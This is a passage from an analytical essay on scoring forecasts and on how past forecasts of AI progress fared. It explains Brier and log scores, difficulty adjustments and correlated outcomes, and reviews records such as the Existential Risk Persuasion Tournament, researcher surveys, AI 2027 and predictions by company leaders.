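In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI and other threats. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups did terribly on the Brier score, with 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The experts' lead is much clearer under the log penalty, at 2.45 against 3.77.

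The log penalties differ by 1.32, the logarithm of 3.7, because the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Based on this event alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1.

Brier scores can't exceed 1, so they barely separate very small probabilities. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% receive Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, but log penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. The difference between 1% and 0.01% could easily decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, so the log score suits questions about rare catastrophes. However, it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that happens, so a single typing error can ruin a track record built over years.

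Neither the Brier score nor the log score has become standard. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. They also point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after unlimited questions. An organiser should therefore announce the rule in advance, so that she cannot later pick the one that favours her preferred forecaster.

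### Splitting the Brier score

A single average doesn't show what a forecaster is doing wrong, but the Brier score splits neatly into three parts:

Brier score = base uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

If a fraction ō of all the events happened, base uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). It is the score for giving every question that same probability. To get the other two parts, the scorer groups the questions by the forecast they received. Suppose that out of N questions, a forecaster gave probability f to n of them, and a fraction o of those events happened. Discrimination is the sum of n(o − ō)²/N over all such groups, and miscalibration is the sum of n(f − o)²/N. (Statisticians call the three parts uncertainty, resolution and reliability.)

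Anna, Ben and Carla, the invented forecasters from the first section, forecast 200 questions, of which 60 resolved yes. Another invented forecaster, Felix, sorts the questions into the same two piles as Ben and Carla but is almost certain about each.

| | Forecasts | Base uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% for all | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
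| Ben | 90% or 10% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Carla | 60% or 40% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Felix | 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Carla's underconfidence cancels three-quarters of what she gains from telling the questions apart. Felix comes close to Ben on the Brier score but has the worst log penalty of the four, about the same as if he had said 50% every time. Whether he is a good forecaster depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. His errors might not matter much to a newspaper, but they should matter to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release.

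Anna's score also assumes that she knew the 30% in advance. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it also rained 30% of the time. A forecaster who used a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.22 instead of 0.21, so a slightly wrong base rate does little harm.

With few questions, the miscalibration figure mostly measures luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of five independent events, the figure for that group will average 0.21/5, or 0.042, which is almost half of Carla's. A scorer with 40 questions should sort them into at most two or three broad groups.

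### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw scores mislead when some people answer easier questions than others. The simplest fix is to subtract the average score of everyone who answered the same question. If one forecaster averages 0.05 on questions where others averaged 0.04, and another averages 0.20 where others averaged 0.26, the second has done better. This adjustment works only if enough people answer each question at about the same time. Someone who answers a week later can beat the average just by having read more news.

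ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing language models with people, has a harder version of this problem because it constantly adds models and questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe its solution, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* On questions that an algorithm generates from public data, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the answers. On questions from prediction markets, difficulty is the squared error of the market price, according to *The copier line*, a forum post that examines the benchmark's code. A forecaster who copies the price therefore gets exactly the same adjusted score as the market, regardless of what he knows.

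The adjustment can link people who have no questions in common. If A beats B by 0.02 on the questions they share, and B beats C by 0.03 on another set, A should beat C by about 0.05. But errors accumulate along the chain. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.02, the combined one has a standard error of 0.028, and real chains can have many more links. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that one leading model shared no questions with the superforecasters, who had answered theirs in July 2024, so its position relative to them is entirely extrapolated. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism, which is fair even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the ranking. The method also assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone, which is doubtful when some forecasters build AI systems and others follow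 elections.

A forecaster who beats other people may still not be very good, so a track record should also be compared with simple baselines. "No change" predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, and "the trend continues" extends its recent path. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat either baseline, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On AI benchmarks, "no change" is usually too easy to beat, so the trend is the more useful baseline.

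Scoring a trend requires converting it into a probability. Suppose a benchmark's trend points to 80% next year, and the errors of past extrapolations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The baseline chance of reaching 90% is then about 16%. The scorer should choose the trend's start date before seeing the result, because using two years of data instead of five can change the baseline substantially.

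### How much a record proves

Suppose one forecaster is better than another by an average of 0.02 Brier points per question, and the difference on any one question typically varies by 0.1 around that average. After N independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√N, so it takes 100 questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, also says that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell skill from lucky guesses, and that the project needed nine months to collect them.

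AI questions are worth far less because their outcomes move together. By the first section's formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)r), 40 questions whose outcomes have an average correlation r of 0.3 count as only about three. More questions hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, but a lower one doesn't rescue the record. With r at 0.1, 40 questions count as eight and 400 as ten. (When comparing two people, r should be the correlation between their score differences, which may be smaller if both lean towards fast progress.)

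Forecasts are also correlated across questions. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025. A year of fast benchmark progress therefore favours that whole group, but it doesn't settle whether their timelines are right. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still have long timelines because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to HLMI.

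So a few years of AI questions are not enough to establish an AI forecaster's skill. Three effective questions are like three coin tosses. If 80 commentators guess at random, about ten will get all three right, and journalists will probably interview those ten. If surprises in different years were independent, a forecaster who answered 40 AI questions a year would need about 32 years to reach 100 effective questions. Questions from other fields build a record much faster, but they show general forecasting skill, not knowledge of AI.

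If three questions are nearly identical, organisers can give each a third of the normal weight so that one topic doesn't dominate the ranking. This makes the ranking fairer but adds no information.

A bad forecaster is easier to identify when he makes very confident forecasts. If an event happens after he gave it a 0.1% chance, either he was very unlucky or his probabilities are wrong, and that single event makes the second explanation much more likely.

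### Scoring a timeline before the milestone arrives

A timeline includes a forecast for every year, so part of it can be scored long before AGI exists. Suppose Gina and Hugo published these timelines at the start of 2026.

| Arrival by the end of | Gina | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 1% |
| 2027 | 25% | 2% |
| 2028 | 40% | 4% |

If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, three of the yearly terms in the CRPS are already known. Gina's add up to 0.23 (0.10² + 0.25² + 0.40²) and Hugo's to 0.002. But these terms overlap. A milestone that hasn't arrived by 2028 can't have arrived by 2027, so adding the terms counts the same good luck more than once.

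The log score avoids this. Gina gave a 60% chance to non-arrival by the end of 2028, so her penalty is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Hugo's is −ln 0.96, or 0.04. The scorer can also score each year separately and add the penalties, using the chance that the milestone arrives that year if it hasn't arrived earlier. For Gina these chances are 10%, 16.7% and 20%, and the three penalties add up to 0.51. If she revises her timeline each January, the scorer can use her latest figure for the coming year.

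Three years without the milestone are weaker evidence against Gina than they may seem. Hugo gave that outcome a probability of 0.96 and Gina gave it 0.60, a ratio of 1.6 in his favour. Someone who thought the two equally credible beforehand should now put about 62% on Hugo. The milestone arriving in 2028 would have been much stronger evidence, because Gina gave that year 15% and Hugo 2%, a ratio of 7.5 in her favour.

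Any running leaderboard will therefore favour sceptics, because whoever gives the milestone the lowest probability leads until it arrives. Someone who says "never" has a perfect score until then, followed by an infinite penalty. The scores also cover only the part of each forecast about dates that have passed. Two people who both give 4% by 2028 are tied that year, even if one expects AGI in 2030 and the other in 2090.

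### Grading pundits and company leaders

Many influential predictions about AI appear in interviews and essays, without probabilities or resolution criteria, and vague wording makes them harder to prove wrong. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland describes a trade-off in writing the scenario between vague statements, which are more likely to be true, and detailed ones, which give people specific hypotheses to examine even when each is unlikely. Scoring forecasters only by how many of their predictions come true therefore favours vague predictions.

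When a forecast is vague, a grader can define its terms, preferably before the outcome is known. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a definition of "powerful AI" that makes Anthropic's prediction testable. Its author puts the chance of such AI by early 2027 at about 6%, so he might be tempted to choose a demanding definition. Because he published it in advance, Anthropic can object to it before the prediction is graded.

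Memory is another problem, even for honest people. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes forecasts for 2025 that its author registered in a survey that the forecasting group Sage ran and later resolved. The forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI revenue. The author had the impression that they had made the opposite mistake in earlier years, but couldn't check because they had registered no clear predictions then.

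The choice of claims to grade may distort results most of all. A commenter on *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a forum post by someone automating this kind of grading, asks for people chosen more or less at random. He says he could name the AI critic Gary Marcus, but only because he disagrees with Marcus and expects him to look bad.

Three projects that grade AI predictions handle these problems in different ways. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own scenario with actual events. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them in the next. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public website that grades famous claims by other people.

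| | Who chooses the claims | Who grades them | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Its authors, from their own scenario | The same authors | Speed of progress compared with the scenario |
| State of AI Report | Its authors, about ten a year | The same authors | Hit, partial or miss |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The website, which looks for the "loudest" claims | The website, with two language models checking | Hit or miss, once settled |

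*AI 2027* describes one scenario and gives no probabilities for its details, so a scoring rule can't be applied to it. Its authors instead estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. Unlike a verdict of "missed", this comparison shows how large the miss was and in which direction, and the authors can use it to adjust their later dates.

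The overall figure depends heavily on their choices, though. They report that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, largely because seven of the 15 concern computing power. They prefer the category average because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of capabilities. That average makes their scenario look less accurate, so a wish to look good doesn't explain the choice.

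Some of the individual figures are just as sensitive. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the authors first published, which contained an error. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that their low figure for AI's acceleration of research came mostly from a new estimate of its starting level. The authors also judged the scenario's descriptive passages themselves, and phrases such as "function more like employees" leave them plenty of room for interpretation.

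Hit-or-miss grading is easier to follow but discards more information. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. It grades every prediction it made, so no failures are left out. But without probabilities, no one can tell whether 48% is good. It would show excellent calibration if the forecasters had given each prediction an even chance, and serious overconfidence if they had been 80% sure.

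The AI Forecast Ledger links each verdict to dated evidence and publishes its criteria, which makes its mistakes easier to find. One entry covers Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger marks this as missed because the number of radiologists grew. That number is a good test of the advice, but it doesn't test the claim about performance, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better. Another entry records the Olympiad gold medal as a hit for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against Paul Christiano. The bet doesn't show that he expected to win, because at long odds it makes sense to back an event you think unlikely.

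By 4 September 2026, five of the ledger's 11 claims were settled, and one had come true. Even if these five were independent and fairly chosen, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. They aren't fairly chosen, because claims that attract attention tend to be extreme. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027, states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which is a useful safeguard. A grader could go further and commit to scoring every dated prediction that a person made in, say, 2025, before checking how any turned out.

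### Short tests of forecasting skill

Track records take a long time to build, so researchers have looked for tests that identify good forecasters early. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. It combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. One task checks whether people understand that 9 in 100 is a smaller share than 1 in 10, and another checks whether they revise a probability correctly when they get new information. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

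Merkle and colleagues shortened the testing by adapting it to each person, as some university entrance exams do. After each task, a statistical model estimates the person's ability and selects the next task to be the most informative at that level. They developed the method on 170 people and checked it on a second group of more than 1,000. In the second group, people's results on the selected tasks were closely related to their forecasting accuracy.

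The real forecasting questions still take time to resolve. For an earlier version of the proficiency test, Telling the Future reports a wait of a month or more, and reports that the reasoning tasks alone explained only about 40% of the variation. That version was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. In the later version, the top 20% of people forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters, but a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so an organiser who admitted only the top quarter would have excluded them.

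These tests are probably most useful for recruiting a panel when the alternative is choosing people by reputation. They measure skill on questions that resolve within weeks or months, and nobody has been able to check whether people who score well are also better at forecasting AGI.

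## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but we can score many past forecasts of smaller AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, victories at games and company revenues. Since 2021, AI has mostly done better on language, coding and mathematics than forecasters expected. Forecasters overestimated progress on robotics, computing hardware and some games.

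### Predictions before 2016

Most early predictions of human-level AI appeared in talks and essays. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third of the predictions said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, as well as earlier predictions that had already failed.

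If people in different decades all say advanced AI is "about 20 years" away, they are probably choosing a number that sounds reasonable rather than working from evidence. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes a version of this called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away.

### The researcher surveys of 2016 and 2022

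In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The think tank Rethink Priorities scored the answers in February 2023. It counted ten milestones that had been reached, and the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner, so they had judged the overall pace well.

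The researchers were less good at judging individual milestones. Someone who gave all 32 a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21, but would have needed to know in advance how many would happen. The comparison is also a little unfair to the researchers, because Rethink Priorities mostly rounded their probabilities down. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. For example, they were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2022, but it hadn't. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it could do so in 2021.

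The score also depends on some debatable verdicts. After a reader objected, the analyst changed his mind about two milestones, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, and the new answers looked much worse. By 2023, according to Alexander, nine milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median dates and none had come later. Part of this imbalance was unavoidable, because all the median dates were 2024 or later and any milestone reached by 2023 had to be early.

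But eight of the nine milestones also came before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance. Calibrated forecasters should expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to come that early, even after every date has passed. Some of the eight weren't really forecasting errors, because AI had reached those milestones before the survey began. For example, an AI program had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Because one product met all five, they are closer to one surprise than to five.

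The researchers' accuracy in 2016 now looks partly like luck. In the six years between the two surveys, the median date for a typical milestone became three years later. Many respondents in both surveys seem to have had a rough feeling that a task was "five to ten years away", which in 2016 happened to be right for several language tasks.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money and questions due to resolve in six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the site's combined forecasts were biased in one direction. For each question, he found where the true answer fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile. If the forecasts were unbiased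 and calibrated, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

Across all the questions together, forecasters' overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. They underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, but this error was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

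Prieto doubts that the questions that weren't about tests measured AI's real-world progress well, so the results may not show that AI did better on tests than in the real world. Some of those questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. Others concerned the number of papers in a six-month period, which depends on conference deadlines.

The tournament's AI forecasts weren't very accurate. Metaculus's log score for numerical questions gives zero to a forecaster who treats every answer in the allowed range as equally likely, and higher scores are better. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the organisers may have chosen harder questions.

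### Two benchmarks that surprised almost everyone

The largest early miss came in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised in mid-2021 with superforecasters on the platform Hypermind. He asked them to predict the best scores AI models would achieve by June 2022 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. According to Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected about 13% on MATH and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

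Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues were more sceptical than he was. The benchmark's creators had also written that scores rose very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

Steinhardt's forecasts soon improved. For July 2023, the MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in his follow-up contest again predicted scores that were too low.

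### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, held from June to October 2022, the superforecasters and domain experts forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type and later in mixed groups, revising their forecasts along the way (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). The organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

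By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened on four AI questions:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
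| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they were not independent. If they had been, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which we get by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each question and multiplying the four ratios. If we count them as a single outcome, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one question. The right figure is probably between these, and closer to 3 to 1.

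Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This is what we would see if experts tended to be optimistic about their own field and AI happened to be the field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

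Neither group forecast well. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of "no change" and "the trend continues" (see the section on scoring). The group medians were much more accurate than individuals, but even they didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

### The forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. They came mostly through its newsletter and social media. They were unusually bullish, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

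| | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
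| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exactly right, two too low and one too high. This counts against the view that everyone underestimates AI benchmark scores every year. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this is only weak evidence of a bad forecast.

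The forecasters' biggest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters predicted $16 billion, or 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to the December total gives about $22 billion, which corrects about half of the error in proportional terms. The rest arose because the companies' revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had extended past growth of two to three times a year.

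### The forecasts for 2026

The LEAP panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, its median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented under the post that there were only 15 problems. The experts had in effect predicted two correct solutions and GPT-5.2 produced five, so a lucky draw of problems could explain some of the gap.

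In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Todd sits on the LEAP panel and includes his own errors. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. The best actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

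The AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025 at least half a year before Todd forecast a lower figure for a later date. They may have done better because they were generally more bullish, or because they eventually saw a reported score of 24% in the survey.

Other milestones forecast for the end of 2026 also came early. In the spring, METR's 80% time horizon passed three hours, roughly what most panelists expected for December. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

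However, counting these misses before the year is over makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A record score never falls, so by October a forecast for December can already have proved too low but not too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too high, but nobody will know until the year ends. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are still large enough to matter.

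Forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were also too low, but by less. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which was within his own forecast range.

The largest forecasting error may have been in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the solution, and doing so could take several years, so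 graders should leave the question open for now.

Forecasts of the wider economy have been much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. They deserve some credit, especially those who expected rapid technical progress but didn't expect it to affect the economy quickly. But anyone who simply assumed no change would have made the same forecast, and the outcome doesn't distinguish people who think large effects are three years away from people who think they will never come.

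### AI 2027 and the company leaders

The scenario *AI 2027* has been too fast overall but has come closer than most forecasts. Its authors first put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace (see the section on scoring), and Todd cites a later update that puts it at 70% to 90%. At that later estimate, an event the scenario places 24 months after its start would take between 27 and 34 months. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its authors should have expected the scenario to run somewhat fast, because they described the course they thought most likely and their median dates were later.

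Company leaders were also too optimistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that AI was not writing 90% of code six months later. The AI Forecast Ledger also records failed predictions by Elon Musk, who said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said AI agents would join the workforce that year.

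Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. If you had assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and 18 months, he writes, you would have done pretty well. That rule is useful for predicting the next product but would be less useful for AGI, since it turns "in three years" into anything from three to nine years. The leaders' claims are also vaguer than the panel's forecasts. Amodei's "90% of code" could refer to his own company or to the whole world, which could easily reach that level years apart. And leaders who need to raise money have reasons to sound optimistic regardless of what they believe.

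In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who correctly predicted the progress in mathematics that followed, a prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Three explanations for the low forecasts

Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts think people's underestimates of AI between 2022 and 2026 need no special explanation. Events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should still happen one time in 20, and because AI capabilities rise together, many of the missed forecasts may amount to a single miss. On this view, progress may now return to a more normal pace.

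This explanation fits the XPT well, because its participants made all their forecasts within a few months of one another. It fits forecasts made in late 2025 less well, because by then panelists could see the earlier misses and start from the latest scores. If a forecaster's medians are good, results should exceed them in about half of all years, and five such years in a row should happen only one time in 32. The record isn't that uniform, since the 2025 benchmark forecasts were good and Steinhardt was close in 2023, so bad luck remains a possible explanation. Even if it is the right one, a calibrated forecaster should expect ordinary luck next, not unusually slow progress.

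The second explanation is that good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little, which goes wrong when the thing they are forecasting grows exponentially. The clearest example is the cost of training AI models. In the XPT, superforecasters put current spending on the largest training run at $35 million and expected it to grow by 6% to 11% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Experts expected growth of 6% to 20% a year. Epoch AI estimated current spending at $60 million and annual growth at 34% to 91%. After eight years, spending would be between $57 million and $81 million on the superforecasters' figures, and between $620 million and almost $11 billion on Epoch AI's. Some participants who expected low costs argued that spending had been stable for years and that faster growth couldn't last.

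Using base rates doesn't really explain these errors, though, because a forecaster can use a past growth rate as her base rate as easily as a past level. XPT participants would have done at least as well overall if they had just extended trends. But extending a trend isn't enough when growth speeds up, as the revenue forecasts for 2025 showed. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was sensible given what he knew, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

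A third possibility is that people misread percentages. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. The odds roughly double in both cases. If this were the main problem, we would expect forecasts to be far too low when scores start near zero, roughly right when they start in the middle, and too high when they start near the top.

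The record partly fits this explanation. The largest errors, on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro, were on benchmarks with very low starting scores, and the one overestimate in the 2025 survey was on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 72%. But the superforecasters also guessed too low on MMLU, which started at 44%, where adding percentage points and multiplying odds give similar answers. Revenue has no maximum, so misreading percentages can't explain the errors in the revenue forecasts.

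Probably all three played a part. LEAP could test how much each matters by randomly splitting its panelists into three equal groups for its next benchmark and revenue questions. One group would see only the latest figure, the second would see past figures on an ordinary chart, and the third would see the same past figures on a scale where steady growth is a straight line (log-odds for benchmark scores and logarithms for revenue). If panelists who see the past figures do much better than those who don't, neglect of growth is a large part of the problem. If the straight-line chart helps mainly on benchmarks that start from low scores, misreading percentages is also a large part. If all three groups make similar errors, and their forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low over several years, bad luck becomes the most likely explanation. A single year of results wouldn't be enough,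 because one burst of fast progress would make every group look too cautious.

### Choosing winners in hindsight

Todd's ranking puts AI company leaders closest to what happened, experts next, and superforecasters and the public last. This is almost exactly the order of how much progress each group tends to expect. When AI advances quickly, a ranking by accuracy will look much like a ranking by optimism, whether or not the optimists had better reasons. Scoring forecasts on dozens of benchmarks doesn't help much to show who had better reasons, because the results are correlated and count as only a few independent tests.

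The forecasters who looked most accurate at one time have not reliably stayed so. A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions, cited by Prieto, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress too quickly. A reader at the time might have decided to trust the sceptics, just before the largest benchmark surprises on record. In early 2023, Rethink Priorities' results would have favoured AI researchers, whose forecasts in a newer survey were already proving wrong. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, and if anything slightly less so.

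Superforecasters are not always the most cautious group. When LEAP asked when AI would beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' own accuracy, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Superforecasters may have expected faster progress there because they knew the task better than the other groups did. If so, their low forecasts elsewhere reflect unfamiliarity with AI research more than general caution, and better briefings might improve those forecasts.

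The misses are still informative. A forecaster who gave 2% to something that happened should explain what she got wrong and show how she has changed her later forecasts. Readers can also reasonably trust experts somewhat more than before on near-term benchmarks, by a ratio closer to the 3 to 1 from the XPT than to the 65 to 1.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

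## Why people trust their own opinion too much, and what corrects it

Suppose an AI researcher, Ines, gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030, while the median expert on the LEAP panel says 2050 for the same milestone. Both assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Experiments on advice suggest that Ines will probably move too little towards the panel's view, and philosophers disagree about how far she should move.

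### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three faults that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five quiz questions right when you got three. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure of your answer, which leads you to give ranges that are too narrow.

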